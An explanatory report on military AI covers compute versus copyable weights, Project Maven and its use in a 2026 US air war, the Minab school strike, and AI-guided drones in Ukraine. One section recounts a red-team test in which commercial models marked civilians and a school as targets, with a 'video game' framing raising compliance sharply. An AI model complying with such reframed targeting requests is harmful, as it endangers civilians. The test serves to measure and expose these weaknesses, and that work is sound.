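# Algorithms, trained models and computing power as instruments of conflict: who can get them and what they change

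## What is different about algorithms and computing power as instruments of conflict?

Algorithms, trained models and computing power are the components of modern artificial intelligence (AI), and armed forces, armed groups and criminals now compete for them much as they compete for guns, missiles and explosives. An algorithm, in this context, is a written method for learning from data. A model is the result of applying that method to a particular body of data. Computing power, or compute, is the processing power used to train and run models. Algorithms and models are information that anyone who holds them can copy, while compute consists of chips, buildings and electricity, which can't be copied. Much of the argument about who can get military AI, and who can withhold it, stems from this difference.

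Models mostly change how well a force uses the weapons and supplies it has. Software can draw up a list of targets in minutes, but a commander still needs aircraft or guns within range, munitions in the depot and factories to replace what the crews fire. *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*, a Department of Defense news report from 2017, described the modest early aim of the Pentagon's best-known AI effort. Its chief, Marine colonel Drew Cukor, wanted one analyst eventually to do twice as much work, perhaps three times. That would greatly help a force with plenty of sensors and munitions but too few analysts, while a force that has run out of shells would gain very little. Hacking and fraud are the main exception, since a model can do damage there without munitions.

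### Why training is expensive and copying is cheap

A model is a very large formula. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each point in a photograph, multiplies and adds them in many layers, and produces other numbers, such as the probability that the photograph shows a truck. The multipliers are called weights, and they hold nearly everything the model has learned. The program around them can be short. Cukor described one of his algorithms as about 75 lines of code inside a larger container of software and hardware.

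Training sets those weights. Alspector and Dietterich (2020), in *DARPA's Role in Machine Learning*, explain it with a small network that reads handwritten characters. The designers feed in images, each labeled with the correct letter or numeral. A formula called the loss function expresses the gap between the network's answer and the label as a single number, and training adjusts the weights to make that number as small as possible. A large language model learns in much the same way, except that the labels come from the text itself, because the model has to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word.

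A common rule of thumb is that training such a model takes six arithmetic operations per weight per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how each weight should change. For a model with 70 billion weights and a training text of 15 trillion tokens, that comes to about 6 × 10²⁴ operations (FLOP). A chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would need some 500 years for this, and 6,000 such chips would need a month. In practice the chips also have to sit close together in a cluster, on very fast links, because they pool their corrections to the weights before each new step begins.

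Using the finished model is called inference. By the same rule of thumb, it takes two operations per weight per token, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations. The training run above used as many operations as roughly 45 billion such answers. One answer costs almost nothing, but a service that gives billions of answers needs its own data centres. Inference has to be paid for with every use, whereas the developer pays for a training run once.

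Copying a trained model takes far fewer resources than training one. At two bytes per weight, the model in this example fills 140 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second line can transfer in under twenty minutes. The recipient does not need a cluster, training text or an understanding of how the developers trained the model, and can run it on one server with a few of those chips. Frontier models, the most capable general models at a given date, are often larger, so the example shows proportions rather than actual spending.

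Some developers keep a model's weights on their own machines and sell access over a network. These are called closed models, and the developer can cut a customer off. Others release open-weight models, which anyone can download and the developer can never recall. A rival can still copy some of a closed model's abilities by training a second model on its answers, a technique called distillation.

### Weights beside a rifle, a missile and enriched uranium

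Six properties largely determine who can get an instrument of conflict and who can stop them. The entries below are rough rankings, and the last column describes a frontier model.

| | Rifle | Guided missile | Enriched uranium | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the first unit | Low: a design and machine tools | High: years of engineering and test firings | Very high: an enrichment plant | Very high: a cluster, data and skilled staff |
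| Cost of a copy | Modest, and the same each time | High: every round needs a seeker, a motor and a warhead | High: every kilogram takes more ore and more enrichment | Close to nothing |
| Visibility to inspectors | Poor for single weapons, better for factories | Fair: tests, launchers and plants | Good: inspectors can weigh and sample it | Very poor for the file, good for the data centre |
| Speed of obsolescence | Decades | Years to decades | None that matters | Months to a few years |
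| Civilian use | Hunting, sport | Almost none | Reactor fuel, at low enrichment | Most of its use |
| Further supplies | Cartridges | Spare parts, target data | Ore, and a weapon or reactor to put it in | Chips and power at every use, fresh data |

People who want controls on AI often compare it with uranium. The comparison holds for the first unit, since training a model and enriching uranium both require a large, power-hungry plant that few can afford. It fails for the second unit because a trained model can simply be copied. It also fails for inspection. Nuclear inspectors measure a stock of material and compare the result with the operator's books, so a theft shows up as a gap. Someone who steals a model's weights leaves the original file in place. Inspectors could count the hardware, which is one reason governments that want to hold back a rival's AI focus on chips.

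The weights of a trained model do not decay, so a two-year-old model does exactly what it did when it was new. It loses value only against an opponent who has a better one, or when the world stops resembling its training data. Alspector and Dietterich judged in 2020 that existing methods worked only where the situations in use were similar to the training examples. A detector trained on summer footage of vehicles may well miss them under snow. The Department of War (2026), as the US administration now calls the Department of Defense, treats models that are "months or years old" as unacceptable. It wants vendors' newest models in service within 30 days of their public release, a rate at which no army replaces rifles. Last year's model is a liability for a great power in a race with another, but it may be good enough for a small group that had no analysts at all.

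The last two rows of the table have opposite effects for armed forces. Because most uses of AI are civilian, armed forces can benefit from investment they did not have to fund. The Department of War plans to draw on "hundreds of billions" of dollars of private investment in American AI. But armed forces then depend on the firms that invest. An ammunition maker has little say over a cartridge once the army has it, while the operator of a closed model can refuse any request. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who signed the 2026 strategy, responded by ordering "any lawful use" language into the department's contracts for AI services within 180 days, and by telling officials to use models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications.

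### Models in data centres and models on weapons

The same strategy promises more compute "from datacenters to the edge", where "the edge" means devices in the field. The phrase covers two quite different kinds of model.

Large general models run in data centres and their users reach them over a network, so using them depends on both the data centre and the link working. Staff officers can have them summarise reports, write code or draft plans. Some are part of decision-support systems, software that sorts intelligence and suggests targets or plans to the people who decide. Others work as agents, which engineers connect to tools so that they can carry out tasks of many steps with little direction. Hegseth's list of projects includes GenAI.mil, which is to give three million civilian and military staff access to commercial models, and a network of agents for battle management "from campaign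 planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it).

Small specialised models run on the weapon itself. An image detector with ten million weights fills about ten megabytes at one byte each, and a cheap chip that draws a few watts can run it. It may only need to recognise a vehicle in the camera picture and keep it in view over the last stretch of flight, which is called terminal guidance. The detector keeps working when an enemy jams the radio link, but it recognises only the classes of object that its builders chose.

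The table fits this second kind badly. A detector of that size can be trained without a great cluster and uses chips close to those in ordinary electronics, so limits on the most powerful processors probably restrict it much less. Its builders usually lack suitable pictures, which need to show the right vehicles from the right height, in bad weather and half hidden. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) found this shortage, which governments made worse because they often classified such images and so kept them from the engineers building the software. A force at war collects these images every day, and they may be more useful for small models than any number of data centres.

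### From stored signatures to Project Maven

Weapons used software to find targets long before anyone trained a model to do it. A homing missile steers towards a radar, sound or heat signature that its makers stored in its memory. Automatic target recognition, which dates from the 1970s, compares sensor readings with a library of templates. According to SIPRI, the criteria were generally simple, such as height and shape for tanks and sound for submarines. Bad weather or a cluttered background sharply raised the rate of false detections, and the software could not learn new signatures in the field.

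Some weapon systems could already fire without a person's direct involvement before the present wave of AI. SIPRI surveyed 381 military systems, excluding guided munitions, and found 154 with some autonomy in targeting. Of those, 49 could engage a target on their own, mostly to protect ships, bases or vehicles from incoming projectiles, and another 50 only advised an operator. Machine learning changes how the software comes to recognize a target.

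Military researchers saw that possibility early. DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, commissioned MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *DARPA Neural Network Study* (1989) on the type of learning formula described above. According to Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond*, a DARPA study of that period recommended spending $400 million over eight years. In *Neural Networks for Automatic Target Recognition* (1990), the physicist Michael Roth explained that the old approach often raised false alarms because the same tank looks different in another light or from another angle, and may stand behind a tree. A network that learned from examples would spare engineers the enormous labour of writing rules for every case, but Roth thought target recognition still needed substantial work before anyone could use it in operations. NATO's aerospace research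 group, AGARD (1991), published chapters on neural networks for target recognition and for military robots.

Then other statistical methods took over for the better part of two decades. Alspector and Dietterich attribute the delay largely to computing power, because networks with many layers needed more of it than earlier researchers could get. That changed in 2012, when a deep network won an annual image-recognition contest by a huge margin, on a data set of 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories. Alspector and Dietterich credit much larger data sets, better training algorithms and the use of graphics processors, chips that do many calculations in parallel. Anyone who reads new algorithms in a journal can use them, but a government can buy or hoard data and processors, or deny them to others. From this point, compute begins to matter as a strategic asset.

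Weapons were slower to adopt machine learning. SIPRI reported in late 2017 that developers of target recognition had so far used it only in experiments. The institute cited the lack of data and the unpredictability of neural networks. Engineers could see what went into a network and what came out, but could hardly explain the steps between. In one test, researchers changed a picture of a lion in ways no human eye could detect, and the software labelled it a library.

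Project Maven avoided the problem by starting with tools for analysts instead of weapons. Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work founded it on 26 April 2017 with a two-page Department of Defense memorandum, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)*. The team's first job was to automate part of the analysis of drone video from the campaign against Islamic State. Work told it to organise the labelling of data, find the necessary computing resources, and fit the results into existing programmes in 90-day sprints. According to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the team began with six people, its tools were soon in use against Islamic State, and intelligence staff praised the tools.

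"You don't buy AI like you buy ammunition," Cukor said that year. His team wanted software that could identify 38 classes of object. Before training it, the team had to clean and label its own footage, with help from a commercial labelling firm, and buy graphics processors. Someone would then have to keep adjusting the algorithms for as long as they were in service. Cukor also said that AI would not be selecting targets in combat any time soon.

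By January 2026 the department's approach had changed considerably. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (Holland & Knight, 2026) describes three coordinated memoranda issued on 9 January and a speech by Hegseth three days later. In the strategy memorandum he orders the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force, through seven lead projects that must each give a first demonstration within six months. Maven had commissioned algorithms for a short list of objects, whereas the new policy is to take finished general models from commercial vendors and replace them as fast as the vendors release new ones. Hegseth put speed ahead of the unpredictability that had worried SIPRI, arguing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment is the degree to which a model does what its makers and users intend. Military exercises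 that make no meaningful use of AI now face a review of their funding. All this shows what the department wants, but gives little evidence of how well the models work in battle.

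## How do armed forces use large AI models to plan and target?

The best evidence so far comes from the US air war against Iran (Operation Epic Fury), which began on 28 February 2026. US forces coordinated the bombing with the Maven Smart System, a software platform that grew out of Cukor's project. The data-analysis company Palantir builds the platform. It became the main contractor after Google withdrew in 2018, after employee protests against the work. Every US combatant command, a headquarters that runs operations in a region or a field, now uses the platform, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026).

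### From a camera to a strike

Palantir and the Pentagon have published demonstrations of what happens after a drone films a missile launcher parked beside some trees. The explainer *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, combines these demonstrations with unpublished Palantir documents and interviews from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*.

Besides the drone's video, Maven takes in satellite images, radar, intercepted communications and written reports. Manson counted 179 data sources in the version that US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs operations in the Middle East, was using in 2024. Computer-vision models trained for this narrow job go through the video and put a yellow box around anything that looks like a launcher. An analyst then confirms or corrects the label.

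The software then fuses the data by putting the launcher on a shared map with the positions of friendly forces, nearby civilians and information about the place from other sources. Much of this is ordinary data engineering rather than AI, but it may save the most labour. Cukor said in March 2026 that before such tools existed, his people spent 97 percent of their time assembling the data and 3 percent analysing it.

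After a vision model locates objects of known classes, a language model can search written reports, answer an analyst's questions in plain English, look for patterns across thousands of detections and suggest what the enemy may intend. CSIS credits this part of Maven to Anthropic's Claude. Court filings that came to light in June 2026 indicate that a government version of xAI's Grok also ran in Maven during the war.

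If the analyst nominates the launcher as a target, an algorithm lists the aircraft, drones or guns that could hit it and ranks them by time to strike, distance and fuel. An officer approves or rejects the strike, and any order goes out from the same screen. The munition follows its own guidance and isn't steered by Maven. Afterwards drones or satellites take new images of the site, which analysts use to assess the damage.

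Demonstrations don't clearly show how much of the target nomination the software does by itself. The Washington Post reported in March that Maven was generating and prioritising targets in Iran, while Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands CENTCOM, said that people made the final decisions about what to attack and when. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* gives both accounts, which are compatible because a person can approve a list that software drew up.

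Most claims about speed come from people with a stake in the system. An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produced Maven's vision models, told Manson that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that language models had made it another five times faster. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, whose office runs Maven, told Congress in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that the platform had compressed targeting "from days into seconds". A page later he said it had cut the time to synchronise targeting in the Middle East from weeks to hours. He may have meant different steps, but he defined neither. The most concrete figure comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024, which had no real enemy trying to hide. In them, about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched a targeting cell of more than 2,000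 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

### 13,000 targets and a shortage of computing power

By Stanley's count, US forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. They struck more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours, which according to CSIS was ten times what was possible before Maven. These numbers don't measure how many of the targets were the right ones or what the strikes achieved. The pace also depended on a large supply of aircraft and missiles. Stanley said in September that the war had shown the need for a better way to plan operations around a 90-day picture of the munitions stock.

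The use of language models jumped too. A Pentagon spokesperson put peak use at about 20 billion tokens a day, some 45 times the earlier peak, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* (2026). Stanley's figure of 894 million tokens a day covers only use by agents. "My biggest fear is really not the adversary at this point," he said at a conference in May, and he called compute a bottleneck, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD planning to address compute ‘bottleneck’ that could hinder AI proliferation*. He feared that computing capacity would fall behind demand, but he did not say that Maven had run out of it during the war.

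Twenty billion tokens is a modest load by commercial standards. At two operations per weight per token, a model with 70 billion weights would need about 2.8 × 10²¹ operations to process them. About 80 of the chips described earlier could do that in a day. Frontier models are larger, chips seldom run at full speed, demand comes in bursts and the vision models need their own capacity, so the true requirement may be dozens of times higher. Even then, it would fill only a small part of a large commercial data centre. The shortage therefore seems to be of approved hardware on classified networks, which the Pentagon can't fix just by renting more machines from a public cloud.

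By May the department had signed agreements with eight companies, among them OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Microsoft, to run their products on those networks. It is also planning an "AI Arsenal" of computing centres in three sizes. The largest, of 100 megawatts or more, would train models on classified data. Regional centres of 10 megawatts or more would adapt models to a theatre, such as to its dialects or types of equipment, and mobile units of up to one megawatt would analyse drone footage in the field without an outside connection. For now the Pentagon also relies on private sites. Iran attacked commercial data centres in the Gulf early in the war, and the Justice Department has argued that national security requires the data centres at issue in a Mississippi pollution lawsuit, as Terrill reported in *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (2026).

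### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The strike killed 123 children, according to Bloomberg's account of an unpublished Pentagon inquiry, which Hindustan Times summarised in *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. A UN-backed fact-finding mission put the total death toll at 157.

The school stood on land that had once been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps compound. Walls and separate entrances had since separated it from the rest of the compound, and satellite images showed a playground and sports markings. Officials familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that an intelligence analyst had noticed some of the changes as early as 2019, but had recorded them in a system not linked to the main targeting database. That database still listed the site as a Guard Corps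 facility.

The error therefore predated the software that passed it on. It should have been caught during fusion, one of the steps described above, but Maven can combine only the records people have connected to it, and on a map a wrong record looks as reliable as a correct one. The officials also cited the order for an overwhelming opening assault, which left less time to finalise targets, and the Pentagon's cuts to the staff who work on protecting civilians. They said some CENTCOM personnel had relied too heavily on Maven, expecting it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence.

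According to Hindustan Times, Palantir replied that it was not responsible for checking the data or spotting gaps in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software caused the mistake. A source told Bloomberg that after the attack Palantir built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. This suggests the earlier version had no such check, or at least not a good one.

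AI's role in the Minab school strike remains unconfirmed. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). That could mean that a model singled out the building, or only that the software passed along an entry from the old database. David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed a human made the final call but offered no new evidence. Lawmakers called for the findings in July, as Stewart and Ali reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026), but the inquiry was still unpublished in late October. The UN mission did not need to settle AI's role to find reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, because responsibility for that crime does not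 depend on which software officers used.

### What commercial models do when asked for targets

The same school appears in Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), which tests whether ordinary commercial models will do a narrow part of a weapon system's work. Vals AI, a San Francisco model evaluation company, published it on 17 November. Its researchers Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov tested 14 models from eight developers, according to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026).

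Jaff and Ozerov built a 3D scene of a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine, with soldiers, civilians, journalists, ambulances and medics, and placed almost 200 camera views in it. Models had to mark the military targets in these views. In a separate exercise, models reported whether people were visible in a long series of drone pictures. A simulated strike followed each positive report, and the model was then shown the result. The last exercise used real satellite photographs of Minab. They never asked a model to decide on a strike, because models typically refuse to do so.

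About half of the models picked targets when simply asked, according to *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds* (Terrill, 2026). On the drone scenes, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, marked at least one target in 79 percent of its responses. NDTV, the Indian broadcaster, gives 78 percent for both DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and the American model Inkling 2 Small, 73 percent for Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and 71 percent for its Opus 5.5. The rate was much lower for Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5, at 36 percent, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at 6 percent. When the researchers claimed that the battlefield came from a video game, Sonnet's rate rose to 82 percent and Astra's to 92, according to IBTimes UK's *Claude's Terrifying Drone Warfare Weakness Revealed*. The developers run automatic filters against requests about biological weapons or cyberattacks, but no filter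 blocked any request in this test. Models often marked civilians, ambulances and surrendering soldiers, and most continued after seeing pictures of casualties.

Opus 5.5 marked the Minab school in 22 of 32 trials, and in 23 of 32 when the researchers mentioned a game. No other company's model reached more than about half that rate, and OpenAI's three models never marked it. With only 32 trials, the true rate for Opus could be anywhere from about 50 to 80 percent, but chance can't explain the gap between Opus and OpenAI's models. The zeros are hard to interpret because a model scores zero both if it recognises a school and if it declines to mark anything.

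Models' willingness to mark targets also changed a lot between releases. Anthropic's Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, marked a target in 6 percent of its satellite responses and Opus 5.5 in 92 percent, while xAI's Grok fell from 44 percent to 13 percent over the same period. The researchers link Anthropic's change to the new constitution it published in January 2026, a document on how Claude should behave that no longer stresses peacefulness as the old one did. The timing fits, but the test compared finished models and could not isolate the cause.

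Vals AI measured the models' willingness to mark targets. It did not test whether the marks were accurate, whether they respected the law of armed conflict or how the models would perform in a military workflow. It also used commercial versions, which may differ from those that armed forces receive. Maven's detections come from vision models built for that purpose, and its analysts usually have more than one photograph to work from. The test did not show that Claude had any part in the real strike. An army with its own contract should worry more about the marks on the school than about refusals, which are a nuisance. The missing filters matter more for a group that no company would knowingly supply. The researchers thought that general models were too slow, and computers on drones too weak, for targeting in real time. According to UA.News' *Vals startup finds AI can be induced to label civilians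 as targets*, they saw a more immediate risk in using the models to label combat video in bulk, which would supply the training pictures that builders of small detectors lack.

Anthropic called the results unacceptable and said the examples were "very clearly against our rules". On 8 October it had published rules that bar customers from using Claude to build software for targeting or fire control. It told reporters it had begun work on further safeguards before the test came out. OpenAI said it prohibits using its public models to facilitate violence and is working on changes that cover drones.

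### Anthropic, the Pentagon and "any lawful use"

By then Anthropic had spent most of the year in dispute with the Pentagon over what Claude may do. Claude became the first frontier model on the department's classified networks in November 2024, through a partnership with Palantir, and the Pentagon expanded the work with a contract in July 2025. Anthropic's terms prohibited mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. When the two sides renegotiated in early 2026, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand to drop those limits and accept "any lawful use", the wording that Hegseth had ordered into the department's AI contracts that January.

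The Pentagon held that the law sets the limits on its operations and that a vendor may not add others. Anthropic bases its refusal partly on reliability. In November it was still arguing that "today's frontier AI systems are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" (quoted in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*). Anthropic's critics in the administration claimed that Claude's built-in safeguards had got in the way during the operation to capture the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro and had put personnel at risk.

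Around the start of March, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth designated Anthropic, which makes Claude, a supply-chain risk, barring contractors from using its models in military work. A week into the Iran war, Fortune (2026) reported that the armed forces were still using Claude there. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, admitted that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and that fitting another model into classified systems took a lot of work. Anthropic had leverage roughly until that work was done. The government's sanction had a wider effect because it covered every firm that wanted Pentagon business.

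The courts have disagreed, though on somewhat different legal grounds. In August a court in San Francisco found the exclusion of Anthropic excessive. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. Two days later Trump dined with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *Trump over dinner with Amodei* (2026), in the Italian newspaper Il Foglio, judged it plausible that the Supreme Court would have to resolve the conflict unless talks between the two men ended it first. By then the Pentagon had replaced Anthropic with OpenAI.

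Some critics think the dispute is over the wrong limit. *Testing the Limits* (Dorsey, 2026) calls the companies' limits "a remarkably low bar" because a ban on weapons that act with no human involved leaves out the decision-support tools that the same companies are helping to build. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, adds that a model too unreliable for an autonomous weapon is also too unreliable for decision support. Often the only difference between the two uses is that a person approves the decision-support tool's output, and people tend to defer to machines. The objection is weaker when that person has time and an independent source to check the output against. If the officials who spoke to Bloomberg are right, the staff who approved the Minab strike were short of both.

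### The Pentagon's own rules

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, last updated in January 2023, sets US policy on autonomy in weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The directive doesn't ban such weapons, but designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also review many of these weapons before development and again before fielding. Because the reviews apply to weapons, a system like Maven, where a person approves each strike, is largely not subject to them, even though it can influence thousands of strikes in a month.

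A 2021 memo gives softer guidance on military AI in general, setting out six tenets of responsible AI that include oversight, verification and monitoring in use. On 14 October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported on how closely projects follow them. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story, the GAO surveyed officials from 10 of the more than 300 AI projects under way. Some of the 10 were tools for identifying targets. Four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, six said their teams had found risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system once in service.

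Ten answers are too few to represent 300 projects. Some of the 10 projects were at an early stage, and most had taken at least first steps towards the tenets. The staffing figures are firmer evidence. The Pentagon division that teaches the guidelines had permission to hire 10 people but had filled three posts by February. The GAO recommended that the department fix the understaffing and define the duties of the office that oversees AI. The Pentagon agreed, but had done neither by 22 October.

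### Ukraine, Israel and China

The United States has shared Maven selectively. Ukraine received a version that gave its commanders a clearer picture of the battlefield but left out the most advanced functions and precise targeting data, according to Vision of Humanity, a site of the Institute for Economics and Peace. The United States got a live test of its system in return.

In the Gaza war that began in October 2023, Israeli forces used two tools built by Israel, Habsora ("the Gospel"), which proposes buildings to strike, and Lavender, which rates people. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call, citing six intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The officers said that an internal check had found errors in about 10 percent of cases and that some officers had spent around 20 seconds on each name.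 The Israeli military denied that it uses AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. Outsiders have not been able to examine the system, so the error rate is known only from the officers' accounts.

Neither system appears to be a language model. Israeli forces used general models for supporting work. The Associated Press reported in February 2025 that they were using Microsoft and OpenAI products to transcribe and translate intercepted communications, which they then checked against their own targeting systems. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to a unit of the Israeli defence ministry, after The Guardian reported that the unit was storing Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Like Anthropic, Microsoft claimed a say in a customer's military work, and it could enforce its decision at once because it ran the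 servers.

Public evidence about China consists mostly of purchasing records and research papers, and much of it is several years old. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined 343 AI contracts that units of the People's Liberation Army and state arms companies had awarded in 2020. The contracts were for intelligence analysis, target recognition and autonomous vehicles, among other things, and the centre estimated military spending on AI at more than $1.6 billion a year. These records show what units hoped to get, but the results have not yet been tested in war.

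Chinese researchers have also adapted American models. Reuters reported in November 2024 that a group including members of the army's Academy of Military Science had turned an early version of Meta's open-weight Llama into ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and processing military intelligence. The experiment was small and the model already dated. Meta objected that its terms forbade military use, but it could not cut off the researchers' access because they had their own copy of the weights.

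## What does a small model on a drone change?

Like the researchers who kept their own copy of Llama, a drone that carries its own vision model can keep using it after someone cuts the connection, as enemy jamming crews in Ukraine routinely do. Many of the strike drones there are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft with an explosive charge whose pilots steer by live video from an onboard camera.

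A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies that carry the pilot's commands. Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance, so a jammer has the advantage close to whatever it protects. If a drone is 500 metres from the jammer and ten kilometres from its pilot, and both transmit at equal power, the jammer's signal arrives 400 times as strong as the pilot's. The drone also sinks behind trees and hills as it dives, which weakens the pilot's signal further. Pilots therefore tend to lose control in the last seconds, when they most need it. Oleksandr Bornyakov, a Ukrainian deputy minister, said Russian tactical jammers tend to work within 500 to 1,000 metres of the target, according to the defence publisher Janes. A camera takes in only light, so radio noise doesn't stop it from seeing the target.

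### The last 500 metres

*How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (NPR, 2026) describes a test that its reporter watched near Kyiv of a drone made by the Ukrainian firm The Fourth Law. The pilot steered the drone towards an old car moving along a dirt road and selected the car on his monitor. When a red flash showed that the software had locked on, he let go of the control stick, and the drone flew itself to the car while its small computer corrected the course. The software takes over for the last 500 metres at most. Its neural network learned from hours of combat footage to recognise vehicles, tanks and flying objects.

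Simpler systems lock on to a patch of pixels and follow it without recognising what it shows. They can lose the target when it drives through shadow or under trees. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, says in the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* that his network keeps hold of the target in those conditions. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, by the CSIS researcher Kateryna Bondar (2026), describes a crude but robust Russian version on the Molniya, a drone made of foam and plywood. After the operator locks on, the software follows a moving object that stands out from its background, without identifying whether it is a tank or a tractor.

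Onboard vision is one of several ways to counter jamming. Some FPV drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jammers cannot affect, and Ukraine delivered almost as many of these in under four months of 2026 as in all of 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year's fiber-optic drone total*. The cable's weight reduces the amount of explosives the drone can carry and shortens its flight. Russian guided bombs also became much more accurate in 2026 despite Ukrainian jamming, and researchers attribute the improvement to better satellite navigation, according to Militarnyi's *Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* (2026).

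### Navigation, target selection and swarms

In the test near Kyiv, a person found the target, chose it and flew the drone most of the way, though sellers and journalists often call all of these drones autonomous. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, from June 2025, reported that drones on both sides could home in on a target or navigate without satellites, but generally needed an operator to identify the target and people to retrain the model for new conditions.

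A drone can work out where it is without satellites, typically by comparing the ground below with stored images. In one trial in western Ukraine, an expensive reconnaissance drone photographed a car from every angle and passed the pictures to a cheap attack drone, which went looking for it. Light rain blurred the attack drone's camera and sent it off course for about 20 minutes before it found the car. Navigation without satellites could extend guided flight to a hundred kilometres or more, but an early wrong turn would leave much more time for harm than one in the last 500 metres.

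With automatic target selection, the software decides what to attack. Ukraine's defence ministry says a human still makes the decision to strike, but what the human decides could depend on the length of the flight. On a short flight, the pilot picks out one vehicle. On a long one, the operator may guide the drone to an area where it searches for the target by itself, according to an expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*. The person has then approved a place and a type of target, and the model picks the vehicle. Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that Ukrainian software could tell a tank from a person, but could not tell a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one or reliably tell a soldier from a civilian.

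Russia has probably gone further with the V2U, an attack drone with a warhead of up to three kilograms. Bondar judges that it has likely fought as a fully autonomous weapon. V2Us that Ukrainian specialists recovered in June and July 2025 had modems for mobile phone networks. Those from October and November had no modem or other means of contacting an operator, but carried an Nvidia computer that reportedly ran YOLOv5, a freely available object detector. A drone that chooses targets this way, without an operator, would meet the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. The evidence comes largely from Ukrainian intelligence and is stronger on what the drone could do than on what it did. In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned mission after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled and then attacked. V2Us still carried modems a month or two later, so an operator may have directed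 that group.

Azhnyuk argues that Ukraine can't leave such decisions to people if Russia does not, because software decides in microseconds while human control takes minutes or longer. That argument is strongest for interceptors, the drones that chase other drones, because seconds matter and almost no civilian aircraft fly over Ukraine. UNN's *Next-generation interceptors* reports that, according to Ukraine's defence ministry, one interceptor automates 95 percent of the process, though an operator still selects the target. With people and vehicles on the ground, the difficulty is knowing who they are, and a faster decision doesn't help with that.

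In a swarm, drones share what they see and divide the work among themselves. Ukrainian swarms were still small experiments in early 2025, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. The Russian manufacturer Kronshtadt has promoted swarms since 2021, but Bondar found no evidence that it ever fielded one. Russian V2U drones do fly in groups of six or seven, with distinctive markings on their wings. Bondar infers that they may use their cameras to recognise one another by these markings.

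### How many there are and how often they hit

Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones it built that year. In September 2026 a defence source told Janes (2026) that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 drones of one type, the Hornet, in the previous three months, and that most of those strikes used AI guidance. The Hornet has a range of more than 200 kilometres. The ministry counts more than 200 companies that make AI drones, according to LB.ua's *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026).

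Ukraine's Ministry of Defence also says that successful strikes with AI guidance have increased tenfold since January. It gives no starting figure, so outsiders cannot work out what share of all strikes used AI guidance. Bondar reports that every mass-produced version of Russia's Molniya drone has basic AI functions by default, and that Russia launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025.

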